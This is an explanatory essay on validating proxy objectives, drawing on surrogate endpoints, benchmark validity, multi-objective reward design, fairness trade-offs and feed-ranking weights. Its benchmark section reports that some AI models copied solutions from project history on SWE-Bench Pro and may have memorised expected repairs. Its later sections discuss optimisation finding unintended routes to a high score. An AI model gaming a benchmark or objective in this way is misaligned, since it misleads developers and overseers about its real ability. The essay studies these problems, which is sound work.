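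Predictive validity is how well a score predicts related outcomes that did not go into it, such as whether students complete their degrees. The usual test on held-out data instead measures how well a model predicts, for new people, the same label it was trained on. The health-cost software would have passed the held-out test but done badly on a test of predictive validity.

Consequential validity is about what happens once people act on the score. Schools might drop music to make time for practice tests, or good applicants from poor areas might stop applying. Past data cannot settle this question, because the university collected them when nobody was responding to the score.

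### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) provides a formal test of discriminant validity. The test assumes that nobody can observe the intended outcome but that several recorded outcomes are acceptable proxies for it. The tester also names an impermissible proxy, something the score should not predict, such as race. The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as it predicts one of the acceptable ones. A score passes if the tester can reject this hypothesis.

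The test converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, using a curve fitted to data set aside for the purpose. For each person, it then calculates the log-loss on every outcome and ranks the losses, with 1 for the best-predicted outcome. With three acceptable proxies and one impermissible one, the impermissible proxy has an average rank of 2.5 if the score predicts all four equally well. The test shuffles the four losses within each person many times and checks whether the impermissible proxy's actual average rank is higher than shuffling would normally produce.

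Coston applied the test to records of American law school applicants. A simple model used their admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year law grades would be above the median. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender. When gender was compared with the three acceptable proxies, it was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. The model failed the test for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, trained to make race hard for another network to recover from its internal data, also failed, although simple correlations had made it look acceptable.

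In Coston's framework, a failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small to reject the null hypothesis. There also seems to be a further difficulty, judging by the paper's own figures. About 93% of the people in the data were white. A model with no information about individuals can give each person a 93% chance of being white, and its loss will be only 0.07 for most of them. On an outcome that splits people evenly, an equally uninformed model would have a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore usually rank best even if the scores were random numbers. Coston also tried high family income, which applied to about 8% of applicants. The model barely distinguished these applicants from the others, ranking a high-income applicant above one of the others 54% of the time, yet its loss was lower on income than on grades for 92% of people.

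There are still grounds for concern about race, because the model separated applicants by race better than by grades or bar results. It ranked a random white applicant above a random non-white one 89% of the time. It ranked a person with above-median first-year grades above one with below-median grades 63% of the time, and a person who passed the bar above one who failed 76% of the time. These figures do not depend on how common each group is, although Coston notes that records were missing more often for non-white applicants.

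Scores can also pass the test because the outcomes are lopsided. If 90% of people pass the bar exam and 57% belong to one gender, random scores would give gender an average rank of about 2.8. In a sample of several thousand, those scores would pass the test without predicting success. Passing is therefore not enough without separate evidence that the score predicts the acceptable proxies better than chance.

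Passing the test also does not prove that the acceptable proxies are good ones. Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, with re-arrest as the acceptable proxy. COMPAS narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. A pass would have shown that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted race, but not that it predicted crime.

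### Heartbeats and deaths

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome. His criteria are then

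- P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment changes the surrogate
- P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y): the treatment changes the true outcome
- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y): the surrogate is related to the true outcome
- P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S): once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome

The last criterion is the demanding one, because it requires the whole effect of the treatment to pass through the surrogate.

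Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) set out to learn whether the drugs saved lives. It gave patients a drug in a preliminary phase and went on to randomise those whose extra beats the drug had suppressed. Debra Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months:

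| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests due to arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate among patients in whom they had visibly done their job.

For example, suppose 4% of patients with few extra beats and 10% of patients with many die within a year. A drug raises the share of patients with few extra beats from 20% to 80%. If Prentice's last criterion holds, the death rate falls from 8.8% to 5.2%. But if the drug also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of everyone who takes it, the death rate rises to 10.2%. The drug has the same effect on the surrogate in both cases, and patients with few extra beats are still less likely to die than other patients on the same treatment.

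### Why one trial is not enough

A single trial can refute a surrogate but is a weak basis for accepting one. The last criterion requires a difference to be zero, and a trial may find no remaining difference because it was too small to detect one. The trial also randomises the treatment but not the surrogate, so the surrogate and the outcome could share a cause. If damage to the heart caused both the extra beats and the deaths, for instance, suppressing the beats would not prevent the deaths. Most importantly, one trial provides only one pair of effects, which is not enough to show whether treatments that do more for the surrogate also do more for the patient.

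Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, therefore separate two questions. One is whether patients with better surrogate readings have better outcomes. The other is whether the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. To answer the latter, they fit a line across trials:

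effect on outcome = γ₀ + γ₁ × (effect on surrogate) + error

R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains, measures how well the surrogate works at the level of whole trials.

Suppose the university wants to use first-year grades as a surrogate for graduation, and has tried four changes in randomised trials:

| Change | Effect on average grade | Effect on graduation rate |
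|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | +0.1 | +2 points |
| Smaller classes | +0.2 | +4 points |
| Mentoring | +0.3 | +6 points |
| Lenient marking | +0.4 | 0 points |

After the first three trials, R² is 1 and grades look like a perfect surrogate for graduation. The regression line predicts that lenient marking will raise graduation by 8 points. Adding the fourth trial lowers R² to 0.04. Students with better grades may still have graduated more often in all four trials, so the university would not have found the problem in data on individual students.

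Across many trials of statins, larger reductions in LDL cholesterol went with fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib, a different type of drug, lowered LDL by about 25% and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 72%. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reported 93 deaths among patients who took the drug and 59 among those who did not, in a trial of 15,067 people. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol readings do not capture.

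### Short-term metrics in online experiments

Internet companies face the same problem thousands of times a year. They want to know whether a change will keep people using a service for years, but their experiments last days or weeks. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Ron Kohavi, Alex Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made the search engine Bing return very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The researchers recommended measuring sessions per user instead, since satisfied people come back more often, and trying to reduce queries per task.

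A company with a large archive of experiments can check such choices as medical statisticians do, by finding which short-term metrics moved with the long-term one. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) combines several metrics into a weighted proxy and tests the method on experiments with an industrial recommendation system. The best weights depend on the size of the new experiment, because a metric that follows the long-term outcome closely but is noisy is useful only when the experiment is large enough to average out the noise.

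The archive can make two metrics look more closely related than they are, because each experiment measures both on the same people. If the treatment group happens to include more enthusiastic users, both metrics seem to improve. Across hundreds of experiments with tiny true effects, this shared noise can create a strong correlation between the estimated effects even when the true effects are unrelated. Aurélien Bibaut and colleagues (2024) developed a correction for it in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*. The correction does not help with a kind of change that is missing from the archive, such as a bug that makes the results worse.

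### What benchmarks measure

A language model benchmark for "reasoning" is a proxy for a construct, like the university's score. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the publications defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

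One example in the review concerns mathematics problems from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result is weak evidence of performance on problems with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. But the review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and agreement between reviewers was only moderate on a sample that two of them coded.

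Bean and colleagues examined how researchers design and justify benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied benchmark scores in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If benchmarks measure what they are labelled as measuring, those with the same label should rank models more similarly than those with different labels.

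Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they did with one another, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed. In a joint analysis, a shared response format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did.

Models' accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, followed their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, the model is told that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with new commercial models,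 so buyers may mistake an improvement in reasoning for an improvement in fairness.

Part of the overlap may arise because some models are better at nearly everything, and the analysis does not correct for this. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks is also hard to interpret, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not be correlated. Still, the main patterns appeared both in models from before October 2024 and in later ones.

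### When a test becomes a target

Schools provide some of the clearest evidence of what happens to a test when people are under pressure to raise scores. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues (1991) studied an American school district that replaced its mathematics test. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year with the new test, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for, and they scored about half a school year below the last pupils who had prepared for it. Much of the apparent improvement in mathematics was therefore familiarity with one particular test.

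SWE-bench Verified became a similar target for AI coding. It contains 500 bugs from real software projects, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

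In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the problems (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected working repairs. OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed them, so the percentage does not apply to the benchmark's other 362. The audit also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark.

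The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solves 30% of the problems fails 350, and the flawed tests could explain at most a quarter of those failures. A model that solves 80.9% fails only about 95, and the flawed tests could explain most of them. The benchmark can therefore separate weak models well even if it gives developers very little information about strong ones. Among the strongest models, one that has memorised the expected repair may even score higher than one that writes a different, equally good repair.

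OpenAI advised developers to use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, for the time being. By July it had also audited that benchmark, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. An outside audit would carry more weight, since OpenAI has an interest in how its models compare with others, but the evidence of copying did come from another organisation.

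### Validation under pressure

Lenient marking, torcetrapib and the Bing bug all changed the proxy by a route that earlier evidence had not covered. Training an AI system on an objective is the same kind of intervention, and it is especially likely to find new routes because it searches for whatever raises the score. As the earlier best-of-n example showed, neither a correlation in past records nor a good result under light optimisation is enough to validate an objective, so a test has to apply the same optimisation pressure as the final training.

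A ministry could test an objective for driving by borrowing the method of Buyse and colleagues. Its supplier would train several systems on the objective, some lightly and some as heavily as it intends to train the final product. The systems would be randomly assigned to comparable driving conditions, and the ministry would record injuries, delays and complaints from other road users. If systems that scored higher on the objective also did better on these outcomes, up to and including the most heavily trained one, the ministry would have grounds to trust the objective for systems of that type. The reward model experiments described earlier have come closest to this design so far. In those experiments, a reward model's agreement with people's rankings did not reliably predict the quality of the system trained on it.

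The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a table of surrogate endpoints that it has accepted or might accept. For each one, the table lists the disease, the patients and how the drug works. Approval of an objective for an AI system could come with similar conditions, such as the training method and the setting, and lapse when a developer changes them.

A safeguard that takes less effort is to keep a second measure of the same goal, like the school district's old test, out of training and model selection, and to use it only occasionally. If the objective rises and the second measure does not, the gain is probably specific to the objective. The second measure also becomes less reliable once developers start choosing models by it.

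### When the outcome is out of reach

People use proxies because outcomes are slow and noisy. The university's tutoring programme, for example, raises grades by 0.1 points and the graduation rate from 50% to 52%. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a trial would need about 1,000 students in each group if it measured grades, assuming a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and nearly 10,000 in each group if it measured graduation. The graduation results would also come years later.

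In *The Surrogate Index*, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) partly avoid the delay by using older records to learn how a set of short-term outcomes predicts the long-term one, then applying that relation to a new experiment. With data from a Californian job training programme, they showed that a year and a half of employment records would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years. The method assumes that the intervention affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones, as in Prentice's last criterion, and that the relation between these outcomes has not changed since the older records were collected.

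Sometimes nobody observes whether the goal was met, as with email suggestions or crimes that never lead to an arrest. Testers can then only look for particular faults, as Coston's method does, or compare several imperfect measures whose errors probably have different causes. For example, victim surveys and police records miss different crimes.

Experiments can also be unacceptable. A ministry cannot put a car it expects to be dangerous on the road to find out whether a low score predicts deaths. CAST was defensible because doctors were already prescribing the drugs without knowing whether they saved lives. Its organisers also stopped treatment with the two drugs early, once the harm was clear. Many public programmes are in a similar position, so a lottery for scarce places, as in the care programme trial suggested earlier, would be defensible too.

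Without an experiment, even a large change in the outcome may be hard to interpret. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state adopted an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. But the state was also moving away from cash bail, and they warn that the effects of such tools are in general hard to separate from those of wider reforms. Records can also be systematically incomplete. The COMPAS data cover only defendants who had an opportunity to reoffend, which excludes those who stayed in detention.

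Evidence from one place may not hold in another. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that many authorities buy systems because they lack the staff and data to build their own, and that a supplier's performance figures are a poor guide to results elsewhere. Few of these authorities could run a large trial alone. Forty hospitals that bought the same system could each randomise a modest number of patients and pool the results, which would show the average effect and how much it varies between hospitals. A hospital outside the group could then judge whether the variation was small enough to rely on the average or it needed its own trial.

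## Can one objective hold several goals at once?

A ministry that pooled trials of self-driving cars would still have to decide which outcomes to count. Knox and colleagues list about a dozen attributes that contribute to the value of a drive, including progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car and the passengers' experience. The list also covers effects on the climate and on others outside the car, such as pedestrians, cyclists and the authority that maintains the roads.

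People weigh these attributes differently. Suppose a car can either overtake a cyclist with a metre to spare or wait and arrive a minute later. The passenger and the cyclist may prefer different options even if they agree on all the facts. The manufacturer may care most about liability, and the regulator about whether the law allows the manoeuvre. Knox and colleagues add that the right weights may differ between regions, and even for the same car in different settings.

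Leaving an attribute out of an objective is still a decision about its importance, because the omission gives it no weight. If the objective counts collisions but not how close the car comes to other people, a gap of ten centimetres scores the same as a gap of a metre.

### What happens to the part left out

If attributes compete for time, money or space, a system can go beyond ignoring an omitted attribute and take resources away from it. Suppose a bus company divides a budget of 100 between punctuality, a, and maintenance, b. The true value of its service is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit spent on either adds less value than the one before. The company's planning software is rewarded only for a.

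| Punctuality (a) | Maintenance (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

The proxy rises at every step while the true value falls, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper they presented at a conference in 2020, prove when this must happen. Their model has L attributes, and the proxy counts fewer than L of them. The true value U rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it counts. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its own minimum. All three functions are continuous. The system then optimises a fixed proxy as far as it can. The theorem's main condition is that, for every level of value u, the set

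{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any u, optimising the proxy eventually drives true value down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Without the condition, some proxies escape this result.

The theorem depends on more than a goal being left out of the objective. If the bus company's true value were a + b, every split of the budget would be worth 100, and ignoring maintenance would do no harm. A legal minimum can also change the result. If the company had to spend at least 10 on maintenance, the software would stop at 90/10, with a value of 6.8. A company that had started with 20 on each, worth 6.0, would end up better off.

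Neth makes this objection in general form in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper. Under the theorem, optimisation would do harm if the minimums were low enough, but in practice they may not be. Neth also finds the compactness condition too demanding, because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. A proxy can ruin things even if there is a limit to how bad they can get.

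Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then makes things worse than they are today. With the legal minimum of 10, the company that starts at 50/50 meets this condition, but the one that starts at 20/20 does not. The condition requires only a ranking of states, so a regulator could apply it by asking whether any gain in punctuality could make up for maintenance falling to the legal minimum. If none could, the proxy is dangerous in the long run, although the condition does not show how soon the harm would come.

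Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer several remedies, one of which is to hold the omitted attributes constant so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. Under this rule, a bus company that already spends its whole budget also could not improve punctuality at all.

People could also revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case, a system sacrifices a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch the system off at once. If the system wastes nothing, people can do better by rewarding whichever attributes currently yield the most value per unit of resource. A company that spends 20 on punctuality and 80 on maintenance could reward punctuality alone until the split reached 50/50, and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the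 best possible state, given further assumptions about the shapes of U and C.

Neth points out that people following this procedure would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests that people stop when things seem to be getting worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but people must notice it in time and be able to stop the system.

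### Ways to combine the parts

Once designers have listed the attributes, they need a rule for combining them. Suppose a car can drive in three styles, each with scores for progress and comfort:

| Style | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 9 | 1 |
| Gentle | 1 | 9 |
| Even | 4 | 4 |

Designers have four common ways to choose between them:

| Rule | Style it selects | Who settles the trade-off |
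|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of progress and comfort | Brisk or gentle, never even | Whoever sets the weights, usually an engineer |
| Most progress with comfort of at least 4 | Even | Whoever sets the limit |
| Comfort first, progress only to break ties | Gentle | Whoever orders the attributes |
| A list of all undominated styles | None: it offers all three | Whoever chooses from the list |

If progress has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the brisk style scores 1 + 8w, the gentle style 9 − 8w and the even style 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights select the even style, although neither of the others beats it on both attributes. An engineer who slowly raises w sees no change until w passes 0.5, when the car switches from gentle to brisk. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*,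 warn that doubling the reward for electricity in a power system, for example, need not double the output.

A car that alternated between brisk and gentle drives would average 5 on both attributes, which is better than the even style. Hayes and colleagues therefore distinguish between balancing attributes over many journeys and balancing them within each one. Balancing over many journeys may be good enough for fuel use, but it does not help a passenger who feels sick on the brisk drives.

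A hard constraint can select the even style, and it suits rules such as speed limits, where the public has already agreed on a threshold. But it gives no credit for comfort above 4, rejects a drive that scores 3.9 however fast it is, and selects nothing when no drive meets every limit. Optimisers often enforce a constraint by raising a weight until the system meets it. That weight is useful because it shows how much progress is lost as the limit tightens.

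Strict priority is the natural way to write "never trade safety for speed". *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, which the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a drive violates some requirement, and a priority order ranks the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) completes the order by sorting all the rules into ranked classes. If two drives both break rules in the same top class, the one with the smaller worst violation is better. Local authorities can add their own rules or priorities.

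The drawback is that any improvement in a higher rule, however small, outweighs any loss in a lower one. A car that put the risk of injury first and measured it precisely would accept an hour's delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and would probably never drive at all. Practical rules need thresholds below which a risk counts as zero, and setting those thresholds again means trading safety against other goals.

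Developers sometimes choose weights that act almost like priorities. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains AI agents to answer questions by searching for documents. It scores both the answer and the progress in finding documents from 0 to 1, then adds the two with a weight of 0.25 on search progress. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, but search progress can outweigh smaller differences in answer quality. An answer worth 0.7 with full search progress scores 0.95, which beats an answer worth 0.9 with none. Before training, the researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved runs to see how often each would reverse the ranking of answers. Any designer of a weighted objective could run the same check with little effort.

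The fourth approach postpones the choice until people can see what is achievable. An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every attribute and better on one. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trains one network to produce many such options, and notes that the front does not depend on anyone's preferences, so people can change their minds without retraining. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) applies the idea to epidemics by computing the best response for each of several weightings of health harms and economic costs. It then forecasts the range of outcomes and leaves the choice to officials. Because it generates the options from weights, it can miss compromises like the even driving style.

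A front also becomes harder to use as the number of attributes grows. If 100 options had independent random scores, about 5 would be on the front with two attributes and about 82 with eight. Hayes and colleagues cite a study of military purchasing that considered 17 objectives for a tank. With that many, nearly every option is undominated, and somebody has to narrow the list before a minister sees it.

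Hayes and colleagues object most strongly to the usual practice, in which an engineer adjusts a weighted reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer guesses both what the government wants and how each weight will affect behaviour, and may settle for an acceptable result when a much better one is available. They cite a case in which researchers tuned a single reward for a vehicle clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. A later study tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better behaviour than the original work reported.

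### Is a single reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend the use of a single reward. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. On their account, a squirrel needs perception, memory and planning to minimise hunger, and a kitchen robot would also need language and social skills to maximise cleanliness. They also say that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and different attitudes to risk.

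In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted combinations of goals miss some of the best compromises and that no single number can represent a strict priority order. An agent that has seen only the combined reward also has no basis for adapting when people change the weights. They argue that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain, whose importance changes with the situation. They also argue that pursuing one reward without restraint is dangerous.

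The two sides partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues are explaining where abilities come from, and they state in a footnote that this differs from the claim that rewards can represent all goals. They also suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. If so, a highly capable system could have almost any aim, and its ability would not be evidence that its aim was the right one.

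Vamplew and colleagues are right about the mathematics of sums with fixed weights, but a single number can combine goals in other ways. Scoring each completed drive by the lower of its progress and comfort selects the even style. However, reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards step by step, and the lower of two totals is not a sum of step-by-step rewards. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate confirmed in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023) that such rewards cannot express most ways of combining objectives. The claim about strict priority holds for attributes that vary continuously. But if collisions come in whole numbers, and everything else together is always worth less than one collision, a plain sum reproduces the priority order.

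The review cycle is the most useful part of the reply for public policy. Vamplew and colleagues want developers to compute many good policies for the agent, let a human overseer select one, and review the results after incidents and at regular intervals. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer selects another policy. If the system misjudged the consequences, it needs more training. If an attribute was missing, the developers have to change the model. A single combined score would make these faults hard to distinguish.

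### Goals that conflict by arithmetic

More budget or a better algorithm can often ease a conflict between attributes, but some conflicts remain however good the engineering is. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica, examined COMPAS, the reoffending score discussed earlier. It found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the score had labelled about 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as higher risk. That finding was accurate, and so was the reply from the company behind COMPAS that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups.

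Suppose a system flags people for some outcome in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people will have the outcome, and in group B, 200 will. The table shows two ways of treating group B.

| | Group A | Group B, flags equally reliable | Group B, error rates equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 | 160 |
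| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of people with the outcome whom the system misses | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of people without the outcome whom it flags | 20% | 5% | 20% |

If a flag means the same in both groups, innocent people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If the error rates are equal, a flag is much less reliable in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gives the equation behind the conflict:

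false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group with the outcome, v is the share of flags that are correct and m is the share of cases missed. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the system raises no false alarms or catches nobody. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score is calibrated in each group, the groups can have the same average score among people with the outcome, and the same average among people without it, only if p is the same in both groups or prediction is perfect.

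No weighting of the criteria removes this conflict, so an organisation has to decide which errors matter most. If a flag leads to jail, there is a strong case for prioritising the false alarm rate, because it measures how often people who would have done nothing wrong are flagged. If a flag leads to extra help, missing people who need it may matter more. If the recorded outcome is arrest, part of the difference in p may reflect policing, and a calibrated score preserves that part.

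### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) reconstructs Amsterdam's attempt to meet several such goals at once. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to help decide which welfare applications to investigate for error or fraud. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications that deserved scrutiny, and avoid discrimination. The team chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The model used 15 characteristics of applicants, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age.

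The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Of the competing definitions of fairness, it chose one that requires wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups. The first version left out nationality but still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the team reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference in tests.

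In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for three months. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The member of the city's executive responsible for the project ended it that November, and the city returned to its existing procedure.

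The reweighting had equalised errors in records of people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. New applicants may have differed from them, an example of past decisions shaping a label, although the pilot was too short to establish the cause. A council representing welfare recipients had also objected to the project because its members doubted that the city should be treating applicants as suspects, and meeting a fairness criterion could not have resolved that objection. The city had set out several aims before the pilot and measured each separately. A single weighted score would have made it easier to continue the project, since success on one aim could have hidden failure on another.

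### Weights in a social media feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a system that ranks social media posts by a weighted sum. In their model, true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at 100 or less. An even split gives a total of 20. If the proxy counts only two attributes and the others fall to zero, the total is about 14. In their simulation, every proxy that counted only two attributes eventually left the platform worse off than at the start.

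Real platforms predict the probability of each reaction a user might have to a post, multiply each probability by a weight, and add up the results. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 13.5, a reply that the author then engaged with for 75, and a report for −369. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.19. A more provocative post with a 2% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.32 and ranks higher. According to Twitter's notes, the company first set the weights so that each kind of reaction contributed about equally to the score, and later adjusted them to improve its own metrics, which means they were not estimates of what each reaction was worth to users or the public.

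Facebook's experience shows how much one weight can matter. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus (2021) reported in *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its researchers later found that posts which attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. When the company cut the angry face's weight to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

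Experiments with other ranking goals have found benefits and drawbacks. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months in 2020 (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change measurably.

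*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with alternatives. Twitter's ranking amplified angry posts that were hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer posts from the other political side.

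Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower goal in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. They used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Reducing people's exposure to hostile political content made them feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and increasing it made them feel colder by a similar amount. This is good evidence that the ranking goal affects attitudes, since the researchers assigned the feeds at random. It is much weaker evidence about lasting effects, or about what would happen if a whole platform changed its ranking and users adapted their posts.

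### Scoring answers against a list of criteria

Developers of language models have also adopted weighted lists. A rubric breaks a good answer into criteria, and a second model checks whether the answer meets each one. For *HealthBench* (OpenAI, 2025), a well-known example, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

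A weighted sum can let lesser criteria make up for a potentially fatal omission. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about medicines and 5 for plain language. An answer that only advises calling an ambulance scores 50%, the same as one that asks about medicines in plain language but never mentions an ambulance.

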